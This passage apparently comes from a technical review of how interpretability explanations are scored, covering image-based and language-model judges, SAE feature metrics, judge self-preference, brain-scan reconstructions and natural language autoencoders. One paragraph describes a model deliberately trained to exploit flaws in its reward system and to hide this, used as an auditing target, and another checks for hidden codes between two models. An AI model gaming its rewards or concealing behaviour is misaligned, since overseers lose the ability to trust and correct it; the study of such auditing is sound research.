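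The search raises the AUC on all six networks, but it raises the correlation on only three. The clearest gains in correlation are on the two networks trained on Places365, where the search probably finds better labels because ImageNet's object names are poorly suited to networks that recognise scenes. On the other four, the correlation on real photographs barely improves or doesn't improve at all.

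Circularity is one possible reason. Another, which Zaigrajew and colleagues point out, is that LINE's search maximises average activation, which is closely related to AUC and MAD but only weakly related to correlation. Many of the differences in correlation are also small enough to be due to chance. Calculating the AUC on real photographs with human labels would show whether the generated images are responsible.

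LINE also tests explanations by editing real photographs that strongly activate a unit. An image-editing model removes the object named in the explanation, and the unit's activation is measured again. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. This is more direct evidence than a high score on newly generated images, because the rest of the scene should stay the same.

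However, the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or changed other parts of the picture, so people had to inspect the results. Changes in resolution also appeared to lower activations. In the experiment by Sen Sarma and colleagues, a generator's light edits to photographs also tended to lower the activations of concept-matched units, even though the prompt asked it to keep the objects. A useful control would be for the same model to remove a different object of similar size. If the activation falls only when the volcano disappears, the label is probably right.

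### Can another model check the pictures?

When an evaluation has too many pictures for people to inspect, a metric can rate how well each image fits its text. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, found that these metrics often score a typical picture higher than a correct one.

They built pairs of pictures for the same text, such as a description of an animal near a pond with exactly two bamboo stalks. One picture shows an unusual animal, such as a penguin, with the right number of stalks. The other shows a more typical animal, such as a robin, with the wrong number. Other pairs had errors in colour, size or position, and the subjects included objects and people as well as animals. They generated the pictures with FLUX and used a vision-language model to discard those that didn't match their own descriptions.

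A metric fails on a pair if it scores the wrong picture at least as highly as the correct one. On 1,000 pairs, CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to compare image and text, failed on 71.6%. PickScore, a model trained on people's preferences among generated images, failed on 70.2%. VQAScore, which uses a model's answers to questions about the image, and the language model GPT-4o each failed on more than 45%. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate, 24.1%. In the human part of the study, raters always preferred the correct picture.

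Only some of these failures are evidence of a preference for typical pictures. A metric that couldn't count bamboo stalks and had no preference between penguins and robins would fail about half the time. CLIPScore and PickScore do clearly worse than that, so they must favour the typical picture. VQAScore and GPT-4o could be failing mostly because they don't detect the errors. Ties also count as failures, and all or nearly all of GPT-5's failures on animals and objects were ties. In those cases it didn't favour the wrong picture, but it didn't detect the mistake either. To separate the two causes, researchers could add pairs in which both pictures show a robin and only the number of stalks differs.

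The result doesn't directly undermine CoSy's choice of prompt, because Kopf and colleagues made that choice by using CLIP to compare generated images with photographs, not with text. It matters more for the proposal to have a second model reject generated images that don't show the concept. A filter based on CLIPScore could reject correct pictures of unusual examples and keep typical pictures that contain mistakes. GPT-5 would be safer but much slower. Roy and colleagues trained a smaller open model, ProtoScore, that takes about a tenth of the time and fails on 31.6% of pairs.

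A preference for typical pictures could also hide the fact that an explanation is too broad. Suppose a unit responds to robins and sparrows but not to penguins or ostriches, and its explanation is "bird". CoSy's AUC is normally good at detecting labels that are too broad, but here it can do so only if the generated pictures include birds that the unit doesn't respond to. If the generator mostly draws songbirds and the filter removes the few penguins, "bird" will get an excellent score. Prompting the generator for penguins and ostriches by name would expose the mistake.

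## Do language-model scores track the feature or the scorer?

Using a language model to score explanations of text features avoids the failures peculiar to image generators, but the choice of test texts and scoring model can still change the scores. Researchers have measured these effects by checking high-scoring explanations on new texts, explaining networks that have learned nothing, and repeating an evaluation with one part changed.

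### The highest-scoring explanations of GPT-2's neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) was the first thorough check of the explanations that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for GPT-2 neurons. It tested 300 explanations, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. It counted about 1,700 neurons in that range, somewhat more than OpenAI first announced.

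The researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on every text that mentions the concept and on no others. To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the activating words fit the explanation. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones, so GPT-3.5's mistakes can't explain much of the result.

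The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, so the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the sentences that should have activated them. Recall was 0.50, so half of the activating passages didn't fit the explanation. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The average F1-score was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons, so the explanations were still informative.

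This test was harder than the original. Any activation above zero counted as active, so an explanation that described only a neuron's strong responses lost recall for every weak one. The original scores came from ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random.

The researchers use a simple example to show how a poor explanation can do well on such a small sample. A neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, and the only way to find out is to test a text that contains "2001". If a share $n$ of all excerpts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

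$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n.$$

For $n = 0.001$, that is about 0.5%, so the explanation would go undetected 99.5% of the time. Even a flawless simulator would give it the same high score. The low precision is therefore evidence against the scores, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 misunderstood the concepts.

Among the 300 explanations, the F1-score and the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1. All the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship that holds across all neurons may not show up in such a narrow range. The result suggests only that an explanation with a simulation score of 0.95 is no more reliable than one with a score of 0.85.

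The researchers also tested whether GPT-2 used the neurons as their explanations suggested. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which it completes correctly, and replaced a neuron's activation with the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, GPT-2 should answer 2001. They did this for groups of neurons with explanations about numbers, verbs, times or places, starting with those with the highest-scoring explanations.

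On most tasks, changing these neurons affected the answer no more often than changing randomly chosen ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers affected it more often than random neurons, but far less often than neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept in the test prompts. So some groups of neurons did affect the answers, but the scored explanations were a poor way to find them. An explanation can still be right about which inputs activate a neuron, even if the network spreads the information over hundreds of neurons. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

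### Networks that have learned nothing

Since then, most of this work has moved from neurons to SAE features, which usually score better. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether high scores for features are evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. They took transformers, the type of network behind most language models, replaced the weights with random numbers so that nothing learned remained, and trained SAEs on the result.

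The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version of each model was the network before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Only one of these two kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random embedding every time a token occurred. Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE.

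In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues (2023) also found a clear difference in single-layer transformers.

The features suggest a reason for the overlap. One feature from an untrained network activates on the word "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches or Asics shoes. A random network processes the same word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can pick it out, and a judge can easily recognise a repeated word. In the control, words have no consistent representation, so an SAE cannot pick them out.

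Heap and colleagues measured how concentrated a feature is on particular tokens by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation on its strongest examples. A feature that activates on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. In randomised networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way. Only the trained network had a noticeable group of features with both high entropy and high scores.

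If a feature in a random network responds to the word "trainers" and the explanation says so, the explanation is correct and deserves a high score. The result therefore doesn't prove that the judge is unreliable, and the control's low scores show that Llama doesn't approve of every explanation. The result does count against treating a high average score as evidence of learned features, but Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs miss what trained networks learn.

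An average score can also hide bad explanations. One feature from a randomised network activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation describes people or entities with authority over something. If a judge recognises single words better than abstract ideas, an SAE with many single-word features will have an advantage over one with more abstract features. Reporting entropy next to the score would show such a difference.

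### What happens when the pipeline changes

To find out how much scores depend on the details of the evaluation, van der Ben and colleagues changed one detail at a time and scored the same features again. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, with about 250 features in most experiments. They varied four parts of the pipeline:

- The corpus, or source of the test texts, was the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (general web text), Wikipedia or computer code.
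- The draw was one of five random selections of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- The explainer was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording was the original explanation or one of three paraphrases.

They used four metrics: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a judge reads ordinary texts and rates how clearly each one expresses the concept. The score is high if the texts that express the concept clearly are also the ones that activate the feature most.

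They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Suppose the features' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each feature's score varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.1 from one draw to the next. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so the ICC is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score in every run, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention of calling values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good.

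| What changed | Simulation: Pythia / Apertus | Detection: Pythia / Apertus | Fuzzing: Pythia / Apertus | Purity: Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

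Paraphrasing an explanation hardly affects its simulation or detection score, as it should if the scorer is responding to meaning. Changing the texts affects the scores far more. One Pythia feature received exactly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, in three of the five draws, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Since the feature and explanation were the same each time, the difference must have come from the rest of the test.

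A low ICC across corpora is less worrying in principle, because a feature may respond to something in computer code that rarely occurs on Wikipedia, so its scores should differ between the two. But the Pile and C4 are both broad collections of text, and the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one overlapped with the top ten on the other less than chance would predict.

Van der Ben and colleagues mainly conclude that these choices matter more than the design of the SAE. They compared three designs (Standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) and estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and from each of the four pipeline choices. The design accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of model and metric. The exception was detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% according to the full table and 11% according to the main text. The five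 shares add up to about 100% without including lasting differences between features, so they describe only the variation from these five sources. The researchers call the shares approximate.

The average scores also varied more between draws than between designs. On Pythia, the three designs had average simulation scores between 0.60 and 0.76. The five draws, all with the same SAE, had averages between −0.12 and 0.52. Someone who tested one SAE on one draw and a second SAE on another could easily mistake the difference between draws for a difference in SAE quality.

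However, random selection probably isn't the whole reason for the large differences between draws. These are the average simulation scores for each draw.

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

The averages differ widely between draws, even though chance differences in which examples were selected should mostly average out over more than 150 features per model. They also follow almost the same pattern on two unrelated models. The same is true of purity. Something that both experiments shared, such as the random seed or the way the software assembled each test, may have raised or lowered all the scores in a draw. If so, the near-zero ICCs for simulation and purity overstate how much the selection of examples matters, but they would still show that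 an incidental detail can affect scores more than the choice of SAE does.

Detection and fuzzing have a different problem. Their average scores barely changed between draws, but scores also differed little between features, which lowers the ICC. In the earlier example, reducing the features' standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.05 would lower the ICC from 0.8 to 0.2 without making the scores any noisier. In the draw experiment, detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across features. The judge gave yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten other passages, so changing one answer also moved a feature's score by 0.05. Testing more passages per feature would separate the features better.

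The low ICCs for fuzzing may also depend on the set-up. The average fuzzing score was between 0.51 and 0.57 in nearly every condition, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Paulo and colleagues found a median of 0.76 for real explanations. Scores this close to chance can't rank features consistently. Van der Ben and colleagues are right to warn against relying on fuzzing alone, but their results don't show that every version of it is this weak.

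They suggest that researchers repeat an evaluation on several draws and report the ICC before comparing SAEs. They also considered an easier check, comparing the wording of explanations from different runs, but found that it doesn't work because explanations can stay almost the same while their scores change a lot.

### Changing the scorer

A coverage gap in the scorer wouldn't lower the ICC and could raise it. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, features on a topic that Gemini Flash handled poorly would have received low scores in every run.

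Researchers can look for gaps by scoring the same explanations with a different model, as Paulo and colleagues did with weaker and stronger judges. Van der Ben and colleagues also cite FADE, an evaluation framework by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), as evidence that the scorer can affect results.

Weaker judges give lower scores, but this changes a comparison only if the drop is larger for some explanations than for others. For instance, a weaker judge might be unable to follow one method's long, qualified explanations, and that method could then score below another with simpler ones.

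The similar score distributions of the two strong judges don't rule this out, because two judges can give the same average while favouring different features. In the experiment with two explainers, explanations from Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini on Pythia also had similar average detection scores (0.643 and 0.637), but their lists of the ten highest-scoring features had only about one feature in common. Ties probably explain part of this, since detection scores moved in steps of 0.05 and many features must have shared the top values. Over all features, agreement was fairly good, with an ICC of 0.75.

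A more informative experiment would compare two scorers feature by feature and group the results by topic. If their scores match on sports and grammar features but differ on chemistry features, at least one scorer is inaccurate on chemistry. People could then find out which by labeling only a few chemistry texts.

### Testing features without an explanation

A low score can also result from a flaw in the feature. If a feature that seems to be about watermelons stays inactive on half of all texts about watermelons, the explanation "watermelons" will predict its activations badly even with a perfect scorer. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, proposed a way to measure this problem separately. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. This is close to what earlier sections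 called precision, but it doesn't involve an explanation.

For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it, so if seven of the ten do, its sensitivity is 0.7. They left explanations out of the prompt because, in early trials, including one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. After looking at samples, they concluded that the explanations were sometimes too general.

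Tian and colleagues applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061 after removing rare ones and those that often stopped responding when the example texts were shortened. Most of the remaining features did well. Among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable features with poor sensitivity, although 82 is only about 6% of the 1,347. The true share could be higher or lower, since the filters excluded most of the SAE's features and probably favoured simple ones.

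A low sensitivity has two possible causes: the feature may be unreliable, or GPT-4.1-mini may have written unsuitable texts. To separate them, the researchers showed people several activating texts for a feature together with one new text, and asked how closely the new text was related to the others. The new text was one of three things:

- a generated text that had failed to activate the feature (62 cases)
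- a real activating text (24 cases)
- a text generated for a different feature (16 cases).

The raters, who included at least one of the researchers, didn't know which kind of text they were rating. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating ones, almost the same as the 83% for real activating texts, and only one failed text unrelated. They rated every text written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated, so they weren't approving everything.

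This check is a good example of using a reference answer from outside the evaluator. If GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the concepts, people should have noticed that its texts didn't belong. But the check covered only features with high interpretability scores, so it doesn't show that the model writes equally good texts for features that are hard to interpret.

People and GPT-4.1-mini could also make the same reasonable mistake. A feature might respond only to watermelons as food, while its 15 examples also fit watermelons in general. Both the model and the raters would then expect the feature to activate on a new text about watermelon farming, but it would correctly stay inactive. Low sensitivity can therefore mean that a feature tracks something narrower than its examples suggest. SAE training can also produce such gaps, because a general feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra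 if another feature already covers algebra.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. Explanations of features in larger SAEs may therefore score lower even if the explainer and scorer work as well as they do on smaller ones. When two SAEs differ in size, it makes sense to measure their sensitivity before attributing lower scores to worse explanations.

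### Do judges favour their own explanations?

Researchers often use the same language model, or models from the same family, to write and score explanations. This would bias the scores if models give higher scores to their own writing, a tendency known as self-preference.

The usual evidence for self-preference comes from experiments in which a judge compares its own answer with another model's. Preferring its own answer isn't a bias if that answer is better, so later studies looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong or worse, and found that it often chose its own anyway. In one set of news summaries, for example, when GPT-4's summary was the worse one, GPT-4 gave it an average probability of 49% of being better.

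Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this measure confuses self-preference with error. A judge that can't solve a maths problem may also fail to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and counted only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer as self-preference.

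| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference from votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

After this correction, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. It was still clear for some of the larger models, as the table shows, and Roytburg and colleagues don't dismiss it. The correction is imperfect because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad, and that difference is especially hard to judge for summaries.

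Judges can also respond to who supposedly wrote a text. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges by making small changes to how answers were framed, such as adding "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before an otherwise unchanged answer. Across these changes, unflattering cues lowered scores more than flattering ones raised them. Hiding the explainer's name is an easy precaution when asking a judge to rate explanations directly.

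None of these experiments involved explanations of units, where there is reason to expect less self-preference. In simulation, detection and fuzzing, the scorer uses the explanation to make predictions, which are checked against the network's activations, so a model can't raise its own score just by favoring its own style. It could still have an advantage if it interprets its own phrasing more accurately than another model's. For instance, a model that wrote "legal language" to describe contracts only might read the phrase the same way when scoring.

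Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash to score its own explanations and those of GPT-4o-mini. On Pythia, the two sets' averages differed by at most 0.013 on any metric. On Apertus, GPT-4o-mini's explanations scored slightly higher on all four metrics, for example 0.71 against 0.67 in simulation. A large advantage for Gemini Flash's own explanations therefore seems unlikely, but GPT-4o-mini's explanations may really have been better, which would hide a moderate bias. The paper is also inconsistent about the scorer, and one passage in its appendix suggests that it was not Gemini Flash.

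Scoring both sets of explanations with both models would be a better test. Suppose Gemini Flash scores its own explanations 0.70 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.68, while GPT-4o-mini scores Gemini Flash's 0.65 and its own 0.69. Each model scores its own explanations higher, by 0.02 and 0.04, and a difference in quality can't explain both results. Human labels for a sample of the test texts could show whether the models misread each other's explanations or read more into their own than is written there.

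## Does a good reconstruction show that the description is true?

A reconstructor turns a description back into the activations it describes, so it has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. A reconstructor that does this well can produce accurate activations from a description that contains little information or is partly wrong. Neuroscientists had already documented the same problem in systems that use brain scans and image generators to reconstruct what people saw.

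### Pictures reconstructed from brain scans

In these experiments, a person looks at photographs while a scanner records their brain activity. A translator, often a simple regression, converts the recording into input features for an image generator, which then produces a picture. In 2023, two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, produced realistic pictures that often matched the photographs well.

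In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) largely reproduced these results on the original data, the Natural Scenes Dataset. They then tried both methods on Deeprecon, a dataset whose test images come from different categories than its training images. The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. The methods produced realistic pictures even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape. An older method that doesn't use a text-guided generator gave faithful results on both datasets.

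The original dataset has about 30,000 brain recordings per person, but its images fall into only about 40 clusters, each described by a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test images come from the same clusters as the training images. A translator can therefore do well by working out which cluster an image belongs to, while the generator makes up a plausible image for that cluster.

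To test this, Shirakawa and colleagues removed one cluster of images at a time, such as skiing, from the training data and then tested the translator on images from that cluster. Its accuracy at identifying the right cluster was often 0%. A standard test in the field would often have missed this failure. It checks whether the predicted features are closer to the right image than to another test image, and the results were often above chance.

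There is a mathematical reason for the failure. If the translator is a linear regression, its prediction for a new recording is

$$\hat y=\sum_i m_i\,y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the list of features of training image $i$ and the weights $m_i$ depend on the new recording. The prediction is always a mixture of features from the training images. If these show only airplanes, giraffes and tennis, the translator can only describe a skier as some combination of the three. In simulations, training on more clusters improved predictions for new ones, so more varied data should help.

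Shirakawa and colleagues also shuffled the brain data so that it no longer contained information about the photographs. They then followed the published procedure for StableDiffusionReconstruction, which generates five pictures and keeps the one most similar to the correct answer. Some of the results were still convincing. With 40 equally common clusters, a random guess is right once in 40 tries, and at least one of five guesses is right about 12% of the time, so a large test set will contain many good matches by chance.

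Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the general point as a ratio:

$$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{not correct})}.$$

Suppose a system that decodes the brain data produces a convincing picture 90% of the time. If a system that decodes nothing does so 1% of the time, a convincing picture is strong evidence of decoding, because the first system is 90 times as likely to produce one. If the second system does so 60% of the time, the first is only 1.5 times as likely to produce one. A better image generator can weaken the evidence, because it makes the pictures more convincing even when the brain data contributes nothing.

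### Reporting a floor and a ceiling

One remedy is to measure how much the generator achieves by itself. Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, did this for three reconstruction methods, including Brain-Diffuser. To find the floor, they replaced the brain data with random noise and trained and ran the system as usual. To find the ceiling, they gave the generator the true features of each photograph, as if the translator had made no mistakes. A score can then be expressed as a share of the available range:

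$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

For example, if the floor is 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.90, a score of 0.80 covers only half of the range, (0.80 − 0.70)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.5.

Mayo and colleagues also limited the signal by compressing the roughly 14,000 measurements from each scan into a few numbers. They trained the compression to keep whatever was most useful, then checked how good the pictures still were. The table shows their results for Brain-Diffuser on four measures of similarity. DreamSim and CLIP are trained models, while the other two measures compare pixels directly.

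| Measure | Approximate floor | Approximate ceiling | Performance kept with 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| Structural similarity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

Mayo and colleagues conclude that the methods use very little of the brain signal. The 50 numbers are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because measurements from neighbouring parts of the brain overlap, so a short summary can capture them well. The floors are stronger evidence, because the CLIP similarity is already more than half of its ceiling with no brain data at all.

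An activation reconstructor needs the same two reference points. The floor is how well it reconstructs activations from an uninformative description. The randomised networks in the previous section provided a similar floor by showing how well explanations score when a network has learned nothing.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The best-known reconstructors of activations are part of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026. In an NLA, a copy of the language model called the verbalizer receives $h$, the list of a layer's activations at one token in the model under study (the target model). The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor uses $z$ to produce an estimate of $h$, written $\hat h(z)$.

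The researchers train the two together to make the average squared error, $\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2$, as small as possible. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average of $h$ over many texts. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output this average would get an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would get 1. If the constant output has an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructor has an average error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

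The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations and receives a higher reward for those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors. The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input texts, and later penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that starting point.

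The FVE is already 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The usual baseline of zero is therefore generous. With a baseline of 0.35, an FVE of 0.70 covers 54% of the remaining range. Even 0.35 isn't a true minimum, because the verbalizer has had access to the activations by then, but it indicates the FVE that descriptions in the style of ordinary summaries can reach.

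### Evidence that the descriptions are useful

In one NLA experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had started the second, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrot" to "cheese". They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's real activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, but it is direct evidence that the description captured something that affected the model's output.

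Another test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that rates its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Agents with other interpretability tools succeeded in less than 3%.

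The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also have developed a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that human readers can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. The FVE dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

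### Why false claims survive

The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. For example, an NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. They found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

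They also deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, which is encouraging. But deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, and both patterns were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods.

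Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this pattern should be expected. To reconstruct activations, a description only has to identify them, and a false statement can do that if it indicates roughly the right activations. An example comes from one of the NLAs tested in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of the performer Jonn Hart. The NLA's description gave several other names, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". These are all wrong, but the reconstructor can infer from them that the text is giving a man's real name and that the name sounds something like "Grizzell".

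Šekrst and Geld are most worried about claims that explain what the activations do. They imagine a description saying that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, the second part could be false without affecting the score. The couplet experiment only partly addresses this concern, because it tested the claim by changing the model's activations and watching its output, not by reconstruction. The deletion experiment doesn't address it, because it covered only claims about the input text.

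Their argument shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. How often a good reconstruction comes from a false description depends on the NLA and has to be measured.

### How many claims are false?

Lek and colleagues measured this for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and three that they trained themselves with the same method. A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into claims and compared them with the text, skipping claims about what would come next or about the target model's hidden reasoning. In all four released NLAs, the text contradicted or did not support more than 75% of the remaining claims.

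The descriptions were still informative. From a description alone, the same judge model could identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, with 79% to 86% accuracy. It could also pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A description can evidently get the subject, style and direction of a text right while getting most of its details wrong.

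Lek and colleagues found that confabulation grew as reconstruction improved, in contrast to the original study. They combined the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into an index, which had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the FVE during training. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims. The two studies used different target models and judges, which may explain why their results differ.

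But the reward can't be responsible for most of the false claims. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points during reconstruction training and ended at 78% to 84%, so it must have been around two thirds or more before that training began. This is probably because the first stage teaches the verbalizer to imitate detailed summaries written by a model that could read the text. The verbalizer can't read the text, so it learns to include details it has to guess.

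### A reward that uses more of the description

Lek and colleagues also identified true information that the usual reward ignores. They assume that the activations and the reconstruction both have length 1, as in the original method. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest average error any reconstructor can achieve is

$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert.$$

The error depends only on the average of the directions that the description leaves possible. Suppose that the activations are equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and that they actually point right. Without a description, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left cancel out, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer's score doesn't improve. The description "right or up" is also true and rules out half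 of the possibilities, but it reduces the error to 0.59.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor some help. It receives the description together with a noisy copy of the activations,

$$x=a\,h+b\,\varepsilon,\qquad a^2+b^2=1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and it has to work out what the noise was. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" is now useful because it rules out up. The verbalizer's reward adds up the reconstructor's accuracy over many noise levels. The middle levels matter most. With almost no noise, the reconstructor hardly needs the description, and with almost nothing but noise, only the average matters again.

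The table compares the versions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted, and the second is the judge's accuracy in identifying properties of the text.

| Target model | Released NLA | NLA retrained by Lek and colleagues | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 / 79.4 | 83.7 / 79.7 | 71.9 / 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 / 84.7 | 77.8 / 84.2 | 60.8 / 83.8 |
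| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3 / 77.5 | 72.8 / 78.4 |

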